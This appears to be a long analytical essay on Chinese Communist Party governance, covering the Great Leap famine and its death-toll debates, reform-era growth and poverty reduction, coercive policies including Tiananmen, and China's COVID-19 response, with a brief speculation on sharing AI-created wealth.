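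An official who had reported 40,000 tonnes could not explain the missing grain without admitting that he had lied. Many officials accused farmers of hiding it, searched their homes and withheld their rations. The accusation was believable because local leaders had often under-reported harvests in earlier years to keep grain for their villages. Beijing had some reason to distrust reports of a shortage, and few ways to check them. It had banned private grain markets, so rising prices could not signal a shortage. Newspapers were praising record harvests, and local officials staged national leaders' inspection tours. The director of the national statistics bureau advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders, and to keep the real figures in case Beijing asked for them later.

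Fan and colleagues tested who knew about the famine by comparing decisions made in Beijing with those made in the provinces. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials decided how much of the collected grain to sell back to villages. By 1959 officials in the worst-hit provinces were selling more grain back, but Beijing did not take less from those provinces until 1961. This suggests that provincial officials knew about the famine before Beijing did. Beijing could also have known and done nothing, but it cut the area sown with grain, which a government that knew food was short would be unlikely to do.

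Historians disagree about how much Mao knew. Frank Dikötter quotes him as saying in March 1959 that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Critics reply that he was talking about cancelling half of the industrial projects. Ó Gráda (2011), in *Great Leap into Famine*, concludes from Dikötter's account that Mao and the other leaders grasped the scale of the famine late, and distinguishes "reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance" from deliberate starvation. Mao was partly responsible for this ignorance. When a few reports of shortages reached Beijing in 1959, the central leadership told local officials to solve the problem themselves, and some months later the officials reported that they had solved it.

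### How many people died

Most serious estimates of the death toll fall between 17 and 36 million. The demographer Jiang Zhenghua estimated 17 million. The historian Cao Shuji used local histories called gazetteers to reach 32.5 million, and the journalist Yang Jisheng put the total at 36 million in his book *Tombstone*. The historian Frank Dikötter raised Cao's estimate to at least 45 million because archival reports often recorded more deaths than the gazetteers did.

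Much of the disagreement is about how many people would have died anyway. China had about 650 million people, so raising the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand lowers the estimated toll by about 2 million over three years. Dikötter assumes a normal rate of 10 per thousand. Ó Gráda finds this implausibly low, because the rate had been about 25 just after the revolution. He adds that if the Party had cut it to 10 by 1958, it would already have saved over 30 million lives. Reviewing *Tombstone* in the London Review of Books, James C. Scott puts Dikötter's total about 10 million above what most experts estimate, but calls it "not preposterous".

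A few Chinese writers put the toll far lower. Sun Jingxian, a mathematician, argues that fewer than 2.5 million people died. He thinks most of the people missing from the population figures were migrants who dropped out of the household registers as they moved to the cities and back. Yang (2021) reaches a similar result in *There Were 2.6–4 Million Deaths in the Three Years of Difficulty*. Monthly Review's *Did Mao Really Kill Millions in the Great Leap Forward* objects that nobody can authenticate death figures that the government withheld for twenty years.

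That objection has some merit, but census data are evidence against such low totals. *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine* (Garnaut 2014) notes that the scholar who estimated 2.6–4 million deaths also found fewer people over 65 in the 1964 census than in the 1953 census, with the sharpest falls in the worst-hit provinces. Errors in registering migrants would not explain that decline. The 1990 census also shows a large gap among people born during the famine, though part of that gap reflects fewer conceptions rather than deaths.

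The dispute over the death toll is also political. In 1962 the leadership's prevailing view was that some people had died in isolated districts, mainly because of natural disasters. The Party's 1981 resolution on its history admitted "serious difficulties" without giving a death toll. In August 2013, four months after Document No. 9 had warned officials against historical nihilism, an official academic newspaper printed Sun's claim that the toll of 30 million was a "massive rumour". *Tombstone* was banned on the mainland, but Yang Jisheng still published a long reply in a liberal history journal.

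### Why good farmland was dangerous

In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) found that death rates were higher in places that produced more food per person. In the 19 provinces they studied, the grain left in rural areas in 1959 came to 2,329 calories per person per day, almost three times the 804 they thought necessary to prevent mass death. If these figures are right, people starved because the grain was distributed so unevenly.

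That average may be too high, because villagers needed some of the grain for seed and Ó Gráda warns that the harvest figures may still be inflated. County data from He and Wu show an average of less than 165 kilograms a year, or roughly 1,600 calories a day. This is still twice the survival threshold, but it leaves much less room for error.

Meng and colleagues then compared deaths with harvests. They did not trust the harvest figures from the Leap, so they estimated each province's crop from its weather, soil, land area and rural population. Provinces that grew more grain per person had higher death rates than the others during the famine, though their death rates were about the same in normal years. The pattern also held between counties in the same province, where the researchers measured the famine's severity by the number of survivors in each age group.

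"The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961" attributes the famine to a grain quota system that could not adjust. Officials needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so they set quotas from old figures. When a harvest fell short of expectations, the villages had to absorb the whole shortfall. In the paper's example, region A normally grows 250 tonnes and region B 170, and each needs 100 tonnes to survive. The state takes a fixed 106 tonnes from A and 29 from B to feed a city. If both harvests fall by a fifth, A keeps 94 tonnes and B keeps 107, so A starves even though it grew far more grain than B.

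In the real data, death rates rose with the production gap, and provinces with no gap had death rates close to pre-famine levels. Meng and colleagues attribute 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths to the inflexible quotas. Their findings are compatible with Ó Gráda's claim that the poorest regions suffered most, because provinces such as Anhui and Sichuan grew a lot of grain but were still poor.

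Fan and colleagues reply that Beijing could adjust quotas when it knew the facts. After floods in 1954, it cut Hubei province's quota from 1.95 million to 1.5 million tonnes and sent grain there. Between 1954 and 1962, provinces with worse harvests generally had to deliver less, except in 1959 and 1960. This is persuasive, but it mainly changes the explanation of what went wrong. Slow statistics made quotas lag behind harvests every year, but in 1959 and 1960 false reports also prevented the usual corrections.

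### Ambition and fear among officials

Some provinces took much more grain than others with similar harvests. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) attributes this to provincial leaders' career prospects. Full members of the Central Committee had little left to gain, since the Politburo was almost closed to anyone who had not been a leading revolutionary. Alternate members could still hope for full membership, which brought much greater privileges and power. The study found that provinces under alternate members had an excess procurement ratio about 3 percent higher, and about 1.1 more deaths per thousand people. Political rank alone explained almost 17 percent of the excess death rate.

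These figures are no longer safe to rely on. In 2023 the American Political Science Review, which had published the article, issued an *Expression of Concern* warning that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. An earlier follow-up study, *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014), compared officials ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership. The difference in procurement between those officials was three times the average difference between full and alternate members. This result supports the theory, but it comes from one of the original researchers and concerns a small number of provincial leaders.

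Fear is the better-supported explanation. He and Wu counted the victims of the 1957 campaign in 1,389 counties and compared the counts with what happened there during the Leap. Where the purge had been harsher, officials exaggerated harvests more and left villagers with too little grain more often, and more people died. A county with 226 victims was 11 percentage points more likely to have too little grain left than one with 55, and its predicted death rate in a famine year was 28 per thousand instead of 26.

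The effect is modest, but comparing counties cannot measure the fear that officials felt everywhere. Every county leader in China knew what had happened to the rightists, and later to Peng, just as today's officials know about Xi's purges.

### Whether a free press would have prevented it

The economist Amartya Sen argues that no functioning democracy with a reasonably free press has ever had a major famine. Newspapers report hunger early, so the government finds out, and a government that ignores the reports can lose the next election. His main comparison is with India. A famine in Bengal killed some 2 to 3 million people in 1943, under British rule, but India has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947, despite severe droughts. The Chinese evidence fits his argument well, because provincial officials knew about the hunger in 1959 and a free press could have published what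 they would not tell Beijing.

Sen doesn't conclude that India looked after its poor better. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze compared ordinary death rates in the mid-1980s, which were about 12 per thousand in India and 7 in China. In a population of some 780 million, that difference meant about 3.9 million extra deaths a year in India. At that rate, India had more extra deaths every eight years than China had in the whole famine. Voters and newspapers had put much more pressure on Indian governments over sudden disasters than over everyday malnutrition and disease.

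The Party's defenders can fairly credit it with saving the lives behind that comparison. By the eve of the Leap, mass vaccination and other health campaigns had virtually eliminated smallpox, plague and cholera in China. This may be why most of the famine's victims died of starvation, whereas in most earlier famines disease killed more people than hunger. But the reach into villages that made these campaigns possible also allowed the Party to search every village for grain.

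### Ignorance and punishment

China in 1958 differed from China today in ways that made a famine much more likely. In every year from 1952 to 1957, it had the lowest income per head of any country measured, according to one set of estimates that Ó Gráda cites. This left almost no margin for error. Mao had also led the revolution, and few colleagues would oppose him on a matter he cared about. After 1961 the state took a much smaller share of the harvest, and China has had no famine since, although it still has no free press or competitive elections. One-party rule was therefore not enough by itself to cause a famine, and the Party could learn from a disaster once it had acknowledged it internally.

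Faster and more accurate data would have prevented some of the worst decisions. Mao would probably not have reduced planting if he had known the true harvest of 1958, and the government would have had no reason to export so much grain in 1959. It could have lowered quotas as the crop shrank, as it did after the floods of 1954, and started relief a year or more earlier.

Other failures came from punishing dissent, and better data alone would not have prevented them. The statisticians had real figures and withheld them. Peng sent his warning before the autumn collection of 1959, when there was still time to leave more grain in the villages. His letter did not mention famine, but it said that the harvest reports were false, and Mao responded by making it more dangerous to say so. Fan and colleagues estimate that about 12 million of the 17 million deaths came in 1960 and 1961. Mao would probably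 have resisted a correct measurement from satellites or AI too, because he had staked his authority on the Leap. Local officials hid bad news again in the first weeks of COVID-19, when China was far richer and had much faster communications.

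## Growth and poverty reduction in the reform era

Most people in China were very poor when Mao died in 1976. Two years later Deng Xiaoping and his allies began to loosen the Party's control of the economy, and living standards rose faster than they ever had in so large a country. The Party's defenders base much of their case on this record.

### Incomes, health and the poverty line

China's economy has grown by an average of more than 9 percent a year since 1978, according to the World Bank's country overview, *China*. Kim (2018) put China's share of the world economy at 15 percent, up from 1.5 percent in 1978, in *World Bank Group President Jim Yong Kim’s Remarks at the International Forum*. Lugo, Niu and Yemtsov (2021) calculated in *Rural Poverty Reduction and Economic Transformation in China* that household income per head rose by 8 percent a year over those four decades. At that rate,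 income doubles every nine years.

Life expectancy rose from 66 years in 1978 to 77 in 2019, and infant deaths fell from 52 per thousand births to about 7. But life expectancy had already risen by roughly 20 years under Mao, despite the famine, so the reforms deserve more credit for higher incomes than for longer lives.

The claim that 800 million people in China left extreme poverty is based on a line of $1.90 a day, adjusted to buy in China what $1.90 bought in the United States in 2011. The World Bank's *Four Decades of Poverty Reduction in China* (2022), written jointly with a Chinese government research centre, puts 88.1 percent of the population below the line in 1981 and 0.3 percent in 2018. China accounts for almost three quarters of the worldwide fall in extreme poverty since 1981.

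That line is meant for the poorest countries. For richer groups of countries, the World Bank sets higher lines, using the median of the poverty lines that their own governments have chosen. Since June 2025 the line for upper-middle-income countries such as China has been $8.30 a day at 2021 prices. In 2024, 15.2 percent of Chinese people, or about 215 million, lived on less than that, down from nearly all of the country's one billion people in 1981. The number of poor people has therefore fallen by more than 750 million on the higher line too, mostly after 2000.

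Rich people gained more than poor people for most of this period. The Gini index of income inequality, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 100 (one person has all the income), rose from 30 in the mid-1980s to 49 in 2008 and was still 46.5 in 2019. *Reconciling the Conflicting Narratives on Poverty in China* (Chen and Ravallion, 2020) measures poverty against the official line of each period, which the government raised as the country grew richer. The poverty rate on that measure fell only from 24 percent in 1985 to 16 percent in 2013.

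*Capitalist reforms and extreme poverty in China* raises a more basic objection, that a dollar poverty line takes too little account of the cheap food and housing people had under socialism. Measured by the cost of essentials, extreme poverty was low in the 1980s and peaked at 68 percent in the 1990s, as privatisation pushed up prices. The criticism of the dollar line has merit, but such a high peak is hard to reconcile with the better diets and falling infant mortality of the same decade. Villagers did lose valuable health coverage when the communes broke up. The cooperative schemes that had covered most villages in the 1970s had largely collapsed by the mid-1980s.

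### How the reforms worked

The reforms began on farms. In late 1978, farmers in Xiaogang, a village in Anhui province, secretly divided their collective's land among households. Anhui had been among the provinces worst hit by the famine, and its Party leader protected such arrangements. By the end of 1983, nearly all rural households farmed this way. Each household delivered a quota to the state and could keep or sell the rest. A farmer who grew an extra 100 kilograms of grain now gained all of it, whereas in a team of 100 people who shared the harvest equally he would have gained one kilogram. The state also paid more for the grain it bought.

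Farms now needed fewer workers, and many who left found jobs in township and village enterprises, rural factories that local governments mostly owned or sponsored. These firms employed about 28 million people in 1978 and 135 million in 1996. In 1980, Beijing also opened four special economic zones on the southern coast, including Shenzhen, where foreign companies paid low taxes and could import parts duty-free. Because these policies applied only inside the zones, the damage would have stayed local if they had failed.

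Three scholars offer related explanations of why local officials, who had helped cause the famine, now helped produce growth. Xu Chenggang (2011) stresses competition among officials. Beijing controlled their careers but left provinces and counties to run their own economies, so it could compare similar places and promote the leaders of those that grew fastest. Yuen Yuen Ang, in *How China Escaped the Poverty Trap* (2016), calls the system "directed improvisation". Beijing set broad aims, and local officials pursued them with the means they had, such as personal contacts among investors, long before China had reliable courts or property rights. Sebastian Heilmann (2008) describes "experimentation under hierarchy", in which a few places tried a policy and the central leadership decided whether to spread it.

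### What Beijing learned from policy trials

Heilmann's account makes the Party look like an unusually careful learner. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) checked how well this learning worked. They used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 experiments that central ministries started between 1980 and 2020. The central government adopted 54 percent of the tested policies nationwide. The others usually stopped spreading, and the government seldom announced that a trial had failed.

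Policy experiments are most informative when the test sites resemble the rest of the country, and China's planning agency asks for such sites. Yet in 80.7 percent of the experiments, the test sites were richer on average than the places left out. Ambitious local leaders sought out experiments, since taking part in a successful one was associated with a 22 percent higher chance of promotion. Ministries also gave a province about 29 percent more experiments after one of its former officials became the minister, and the central government avoided places with recent unrest.

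Local leaders then worked to make the trials succeed. Test counties raised their spending in the relevant field by about 5 percent during a trial, but other counties did not do so when the policy became national. Beijing did not fully allow for such effects. If a test county's land revenue doubled for unrelated reasons, the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. On average, a policy's effect on local growth shrank by 74 percent once it spread beyond the test sites.

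One reform let counties deal directly with their province on budgets, bypassing the city government in between. The first counties to test it were rich and benefited, but poorer counties that joined later did worse than before. Wang and Yang estimate that the gains and losses would have cancelled out nationwide. The trial system arguably worked here, because the trial eventually reached many poor counties and Beijing ended it in 2015 without adopting the reform.

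Wang and Yang do not estimate how China would have fared without trials. Even a flawed trial can prevent a national disaster, but only if officials are willing to report failure. The Great Leap Forward also had model communes, and their false success stories helped to spread it. The bias that Wang and Yang found is hard to remove because officials' careers depend on the results. Better computers would not remove it, since Beijing could already choose test sites by lottery.

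Local initiative has also weakened under Xi. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) traced more than 115,000 policies from 2004 to 2020 and found that about 80 percent began locally. Before 2013, officials who devised new policies were more likely to be promoted. Since then that advantage has disappeared, and officials have instead been rewarded for complying quickly with central orders. Some provinces with little wind built wind farms because Beijing wanted them. Luo and colleagues estimate that such mismatches cost 400 billion yuan in lost output, and that the costs of centralisation exceeded its benefits by more than four to one.

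### Strategy or release

The case for crediting the Party is that reform was difficult and many governments failed at it. Latin American and African countries opened their markets in the 1980s and 1990s without growing nearly as fast, and Russia's economy collapsed. Deng's government changed farming before industry, and let private firms grow alongside state firms before it closed the weakest state firms. The World Bank's report with the Chinese research centre also credits a capable state that could coordinate its agencies and build roads, ports and schools. The Chinese centre was assessing its own government, but the state did build the roads and schools.

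Anton Cheremukhin and colleagues (2015) modelled how China's economy would have grown under its pre-1978 policies and estimated that the reforms added 4.2 percentage points to annual growth up to 2012. Over 34 years, that difference would make the economy nearly four times as large as it would otherwise have been.

Critics reply that the Party was abandoning its own policies. It had forced farmers into collectives, banned private trade and tied people to their villages, and much of the reform consisted of letting them do what they already wanted to do. The farmers of Xiaogang broke the rules before the leadership changed them. Deng said in 1987 that the leadership had not anticipated the success of the rural factories.

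In *Poverty in China since 1950*, Ravallion (2021) estimated how much poverty the earlier policies had caused. He used South Korea and Taiwan as a guide to what China might have achieved, because both were also poor, mostly rural and authoritarian in 1950 but kept family farms and private industry.

| | China | South Korea and Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty rate in 1950 | 87.5% | 73.3% |
| Poverty rate in 1980 | 41.6% | 0.3% |

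These rates use a much lower line than $1.90. Poverty in South Korea and Taiwan fell by 73 percentage points. The same fall would have left China's poverty rate at 14.5 percent in 1980, so Ravallion attributes the other 27 points, about two thirds of China's poverty that year, to Mao's policies. The reforms closed this gap by 1990 on a very low poverty line and by 2003 on a somewhat higher one.

In some ways, the comparison makes the alternative to Mao's policies look too good. South Korea and Taiwan received large amounts of American aid and could sell freely to American consumers. Their workers were also better educated. In 1950, 55 percent of working-age South Koreans and 29 percent of Taiwanese had finished primary school, compared with 7 percent in mainland China. But Ravallion found no comparable gap opening between China and the other two before 1950, and most of his checks on the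 data made Mao's policies look worse.

Both accounts are partly right, for different periods. Undoing earlier mistakes explains much of the progress of the 1980s. It explains less of the growth after 2003, which continued even though China had already caught up with Ravallion's counterfactual. Taiwan and South Korea achieved as much without a Chinese-style Leninist party in power, though both were also dictatorships with strong states for most of the period. The Party deserves credit for changing course, but it did so only after nearly 30 years in power and Mao's death.

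### Coercion during the boom

The Party loosened its control over work and trade while tightening its control over childbirth. In 1980 it told most couples to have only one child, later allowing many rural families a second if the first was a girl. Parents who broke the rule faced heavy fines or the loss of a state job, and officials forced many women to have abortions or sterilisations. In 1983, doctors carried out about 21 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, by official count. Missing birth targets could block an official's promotion, as unrest could, so the career system that rewarded growth also rewarded officials for enforcing birth limits.

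The government says the one-child policy prevented 400 million births. That figure is probably far too high, since the average number of children per woman had already fallen from almost six in 1970 to under three in 1978. In adopting the policy, the leadership relied partly on projections by Song Jian, a missile scientist, whose computer model showed the population passing four billion within a century if women kept having three children each. It kept the policy until the end of 2015, long after many Chinese demographers had advised dropping it. By then, parents' preference for sons had left the country with tens of millions more men than women. The population has been shrinking since 2022.

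Household registration, known as *hukou*, has given each person a rural or urban status since 1958. The reforms let villagers work in cities, but mostly without the schools, health care and pensions that city residents received. Until 2003, police could detain migrants who lacked the right papers and send them home. China still has about 300 million migrant workers, many of whom have left their children with grandparents. Supporters say the system spared Chinese cities the slums common in other poor countries. It also gave those cities cheap workers whose families they did not have to support.

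In 1989 the Party used the army against civilians in Beijing. Students gathered in Tiananmen Square in April to mourn Hu Yaobang, the reformist leader whom the elders had forced out two years earlier. They wanted a freer press, talks with the government and action against corruption. Workers joined them, angry about prices that had risen by nearly 19 percent in 1988. Zhao Ziyang, the general secretary, favoured dialogue, but Deng and the other elders chose martial law. On the night of 3 June troops fought their way into the city, firing on crowds along the main roads to the square. The government counted about 300 dead, including soldiers, while most outside estimates range from several hundred to a few thousand. Zhao lived under house arrest until he died in 2005.

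Deng told his commanders on 9 June 1989, days after the Tiananmen crackdown, that economic reform would continue, and in 1992 he toured the south to restart it. China had already grown by about 10 percent a year for a decade before the crackdown, and South Korea's growth survived its move to democracy. Both facts weaken the claim by the crackdown's defenders that it secured the order on which later growth depended. The events of 1989 show more clearly that the Party wanted growth and would still kill to keep its monopoly on power.

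### Whether the Party would share AI's wealth

Lugo and colleagues broke down the fall in rural poverty by source of income. Farm work contributed most at first, followed by jobs in industry and services. Money from migrant relatives, and later from the government, became the main source of further progress only from about 2007, when the poverty rate was already near 10 percent. Most people therefore escaped poverty through their own work or a relative's. If transformative AI made most of that work unnecessary, the Party would have to pay people directly, which it has much less experience doing.

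Xi's campaign against rural poverty is the best evidence that the Party might support people who offer it little in return. By Xi's account, the state spent nearly 1.6 trillion yuan over eight years and sent more than three million officials to live and work in poor villages. Many of the remaining poor were old, ill or living in remote mountains, and could provide little labour or tax. The Henan government's *China's sustained poverty reduction efforts offer global experience* (2026) credits the campaign with lifting the last 98.99 million rural poor above the official poverty line by 2020, and reports that the current five-year plan requires permanent measures to stop people falling back below it. Officials had an incentive to report success, and the line was low, but the campaign did reach people whom the Party could have ignored.

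It was also cheap, as the 1.6 trillion yuan came to about a quarter of one percent of national income over those years. Giving everyone now below the $8.30 line the full $8.30 a day would cost about 2 percent of national income. China can afford that but has not done it. In 2024 the minimum basic pension for rural residents was 123 yuan a month, about $17. Paying $8.30 a day to the whole population would cost roughly 13 percent of national income today, but less than 3 percent if AI made the country five times richer. Ending poverty by that measure would then take little generosity, and the Party's stated goal of common prosperity gives it a reason to do so.

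The Party's other reasons for sharing were practical, and AI would weaken them. In 1978 it needed farmers to grow more food, and later it needed factory workers and the taxes their firms paid. It also needed growth to regain public support after the Cultural Revolution. Without such pressures, it would probably still provide for people's basic needs, since doing so would cost little and bring prestige. Its leaders would decide how much more people received. People living on government payments in an automated economy could not press for better terms by working slowly, as farmers on the collectives could.

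## China's handling of COVID-19

The famine happened under Mao, and the boom began under Deng. COVID-19 appeared when Xi was dominant and China had modern hospitals and fast communications, so the pandemic is better evidence than either of how the Party would handle an emergency today. Officials suppressed warnings for several weeks, then contained the virus for two years better than almost any other government. They kept the same policy through most of 2022, although it was no longer working.

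### The weeks before the Wuhan lockdown

After officials concealed an outbreak of SARS, a disease related to COVID-19, in 2003, the government built a national network that let hospitals report suspicious cases directly to Beijing. Nobody in Wuhan used the network to report the first COVID-19 cases. Gao Fu, who headed the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), learned of the outbreak from social media on the evening of 30 December 2019.

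Doctors and laboratories already knew a lot by then. The dates below come from *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (Oxford University Press, 2024), adapted from a book by Dali Yang, a political scientist at the University of Chicago.

| Date | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 27–29 December | A Guangzhou laboratory found a new coronavirus in a Wuhan patient. A doctor reported seven cases, three of them in a family with no known link to the Huanan seafood market. | Nothing |
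| 1–2 January | A national health official told the Wuhan Institute of Virology not to release its results. | Police punished eight "rumormongers" who had linked the outbreak to SARS. |
| 5–6 January | A Shanghai team sequenced the virus and warned the National Health Commission. China CDC raised its emergency level. | Wuhan reported 59 cases and "no clear evidence" of spread between people. |
| 14–15 January | The commission held a confidential teleconference and sent the provinces 63 pages of instructions. | Wuhan called the risk of sustained spread between people "low". |
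| 20–23 January | Xi approved the closure of Wuhan on 22 January. | A leading doctor confirmed on television that the virus spread between people. Wuhan closed three days later. |

An early case definition made the outbreak look smaller than it was. On 30 December, investigators defined a case as a pneumonia patient with links to the seafood market, which excluded patients who had similar symptoms but no such links. The figures therefore seemed to confirm that people were catching the disease from animals and not from each other. A Wuhan hospital entered two cases in the national network on 9 January, but they disappeared from it.

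In *Dali Yang*, an interview by Peaple (2024), Yang explained that some experts chose the narrow definition because a wider one would have meant too many tests in flu season. That was a mistake rather than a cover-up, but it suited local officials. Officials in Wuhan wanted to protect the city's economy, and local officials want favourable headlines in January, when cities and provinces hold their annual political meetings. Local disease-control centres also answer to local health authorities, not to China CDC.

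Beijing was at fault too. After Thailand confirmed a case on 13 January, national officials privately prepared for an epidemic but waited six days to tell the public. By then, more than 3,000 people had caught the virus, according to the Associated Press article *China did not warn of likely virus pandemic for six crucial days*. During those six days, Wuhan hosted a banquet for tens of thousands of people. The Associated Press noted that the government denies suppressing information and says it reported the outbreak to the World Health Organization immediately.

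Shengjie Lai and colleagues modeled the effect of the delay and estimated that China had about 114,000 infections by the end of February. Medical Xpress (2020) reported their finding that the same measures would have cut cases by 66 percent if they had begun one week earlier, 86 percent two weeks earlier and 95 percent three weeks earlier. One week's delay therefore accounts for about 75,000 infections. A second model, in *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China*, found somewhat smaller effects, with 57 percent fewer confirmed cases and deaths if measures had begun one week earlier and 93 percent fewer if they had begun three weeks earlier.

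For Wuhan, acting a week earlier would have meant acting on 16 January, the day after the confidential instructions went out. Three weeks earlier would have been 2 January, when state television was broadcasting the punishment of the "rumormongers". As Dali Yang accepts, no government would have sealed a city of 11 million people over a few dozen cases. But people who remembered SARS would have worn masks and stayed at home if officials had told them about the outbreak. In Lai's model, published in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, the travel restrictions came too late to change the total number of cases much. The measure that did the most to stop the virus was tracing and isolating patients, which depends more on early information than on force.

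### Two years with very few deaths

Once Xi had made the outbreak his priority, the government acted quickly. It sent more than 44,000 health workers to Wuhan and the surrounding province. It then adopted the policy known as zero-COVID, which aimed to eliminate every outbreak. Cities tested millions of people within days, traced contacts through phone data, moved infected and exposed people into quarantine, and locked down buildings or whole districts.

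China officially reported 4,820 COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021. *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China* (Li, 2025) cites an academic estimate of about 17,900 excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. Even the higher figure is only 13 per million people. The United States recorded more than 800,000 COVID-19 deaths in the same two years, or about 2,400 per million.

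Independent evidence supports the low toll. Early in 2020, deaths in three Wuhan districts were 56 percent above the expected level, but death rates did not rise elsewhere in China. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Huang, Li and Yin, 2023) used online searches for funeral terms to estimate that 1.48 million fewer people than normal died between January 2020 and November 2022. This estimate probably exaggerates the drop, since China's official death rate stayed close to 7.1 per thousand in 2020 and 2021, but neither source shows a large hidden death toll.

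COVID-19 controls also gave local officials a way to obstruct protests. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the health codes of more than 1,300 people red, which barred them from travelling. Many of them were planning to protest because rural banks had frozen their savings. The city punished five officials after a public outcry.

### Why zero-COVID lasted so long

The Omicron variant, which spread much faster than earlier ones and was less deadly, appeared in late 2021. The State Council, China's cabinet, asked a committee of experts to review the zero-COVID policy. In March 2022 the committee submitted a report of more than 100 pages, according to the Associated Press article *Ignoring experts, China's sudden zero-COVID exit cost lives*. The report recommended preparing to reopen by vaccinating more people, adding intensive-care beds, stockpiling antiviral drugs and testing looser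 rules on the island of Hainan.

The leadership did not follow this advice. A deadly outbreak in Hong Kong had alarmed Beijing, and the virus was spreading in Shanghai, which had tried to seal individual buildings instead of the whole city. Neighbouring provinces complained that cases were spreading to them from Shanghai and that they lacked its hospitals. Xi ordered a citywide lockdown. It was supposed to last eight days but lasted two months, and residents ran short of food.

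By then the policy was closely tied to Xi. In May he told the Standing Committee that zero-COVID followed from the nature of the Party, and called for a struggle against anyone who distorted, doubted or rejected it (Pei 2023, *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*). A scientist who recommended ending it was now contradicting the leader on a question of principle. Experts who favoured reopening stopped saying so in public, and the Chinese media blacklisted some of them. Liang Wannian, who led the government's expert group, kept defending the policy and rejected proposals to reopen. Even cabinet officials who wanted a debate did not raise the subject themselves, and instead leaked a letter from European businesses.

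Local officials had equally strong reasons to go too far. Suppose a mayor finds five cases. If he seals the district, he angers its residents and damages the economy, but he keeps his job. If he waits and the cases grow to 500, he may lose his job, because Xi had warned in March that the Party would punish officials whose negligence let an outbreak spread. Zhengzhou, where officials were punished for going too far, was a rare exception.

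Pei argues that the same fear discouraged preparation, since a city that stocked up on fever medicine might appear to doubt the policy. This is an inference, and it is less convincing for vaccination, which the government was publicly encouraging. The Party congress in October, where Xi expected to receive his third term, was another reason to wait. Scientists in Beijing, Shanghai and Wuhan petitioned for preparations, and officials told them to stay silent until the congress was over.

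Officials also withheld information again. Some village officials deliberately under-reported cases, and the authorities locked down Zhengzhou, a city of more than 10 million people, without announcing it. Reported infections across the country fell during the Party congress and rose quickly afterwards. Either cities had tightened their controls for the congress or someone had altered the figures.

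### The November protests and the sudden exit

On 10 November 2022, less than three weeks after the congress, Xi ordered officials to relax some controls but insisted that zero-COVID would continue. Local governments could not tell which part of the message mattered more. Shijiazhuang, a provincial capital, cancelled mass testing and then brought back harsh measures within days.

On 24 November a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people by the official count. Many people believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the victims. Protests spread that weekend to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, where students and residents held up blank sheets of paper to represent what they could not say. Some called on Xi to resign. The protests were the most direct challenge to the Party since 1989, though the crowds were far smaller. Police soon cleared the streets,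 but on 7 December the government dropped most of its COVID controls.

The zero-COVID policy was already failing to contain the virus before the protests began. Reported infections roughly quadrupled between late October and mid-November 2022. Huang and colleagues estimate about 190,000 excess deaths in October and November, before the official exit. The economy had barely grown in the second quarter, and local governments were paying for repeated mass testing while their income from land sales fell sharply. Pei therefore ranks Omicron and the economy above the protests as causes of the exit.

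The timing nevertheless suggests that the protests mattered a lot. On 27 November, a front-page commentary in the People's Daily, under a pseudonym reserved for the leadership's views, promised to maintain zero-COVID "unswervingly". The next day's commentary under the same pseudonym did not mention the policy. Pei infers that the Standing Committee held an emergency meeting in between. Several current and former state employees told the Associated Press that the protests had sped up the decision. Reuters' *How China's new No.2 hastened the end of Xi's zero-COVID policy* reported that the leadership already planned to return to normal by March 2023, and that Li Qiang, the incoming premier, brought the plan forward because of the economy and the protests.

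Omicron and the cost of fighting it had made the zero-COVID policy unsustainable, and the protests probably brought its end forward by weeks or months. Xi privately told a European visitor that the protesters were frustrated young people and that "we listen to our people", but Beijing has never publicly said that the protests changed its mind.

### An unprepared country

China ended its zero-COVID policy in winter, when respiratory viruses spread most easily. According to China's health commission, about 66 percent of people over 80 were fully vaccinated by late November, and only about 40 percent had received a booster. Many old people had seen little need for a vaccine while there was almost no virus around. Two doses of CoronaVac, one of the main Chinese vaccines, were about 55 percent effective at preventing death in people aged 80 and over.

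China authorised foreign mRNA vaccines only for expatriates, although they worked better than Chinese vaccines after two doses. But research in Hong Kong found that a third dose of either type gave very high protection against severe illness and death. Low booster coverage among older people may therefore have caused more deaths than the refusal of foreign vaccines. University of Hong Kong modelling, cited by the Associated Press, suggests that better vaccination and stocks of antiviral drugs would have prevented 200,000 to 300,000 deaths.

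Roughly 80 to 90 percent of the population caught the virus within weeks. The government reported 83,150 deaths between 8 December and 9 February. It counted only deaths in hospitals, although about three quarters of deaths in China happen elsewhere, and it used a narrow definition of a COVID-19 death.

Researchers without access to national death records had to estimate deaths from other evidence. *Excess mortality in Mainland China* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews four national estimates. Huang and colleagues assumed that deaths rose in proportion to searches for terms such as "cremation". Xiao, Wang and colleagues counted obituaries of staff at three universities and used search data to extend the result to other provinces (*Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*, 2023). Raphson and Lipsitch also used obituaries, while Jha and colleagues surveyed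 families about recent deaths. Stanford SCCEI's *Elite Death Notices Expose the Hidden Toll of China’s Zero-COVID Exit* summarises a fifth estimate, by He, Li and Quan, which follows 10,705 prominent people over 65, whose deaths institutions announce publicly.

| Study | Excess deaths | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 0.71 million | All ages, three months |
| Raphson and Lipsitch | 0.92 million | City dwellers, two months |
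| Jha and colleagues | 1.35 million | All ages, two months |
| Xiao and colleagues | 1.87 million | Aged 30 and over, two months |
| He, Li and Quan | 1.44–2.56 million | Over 65 |

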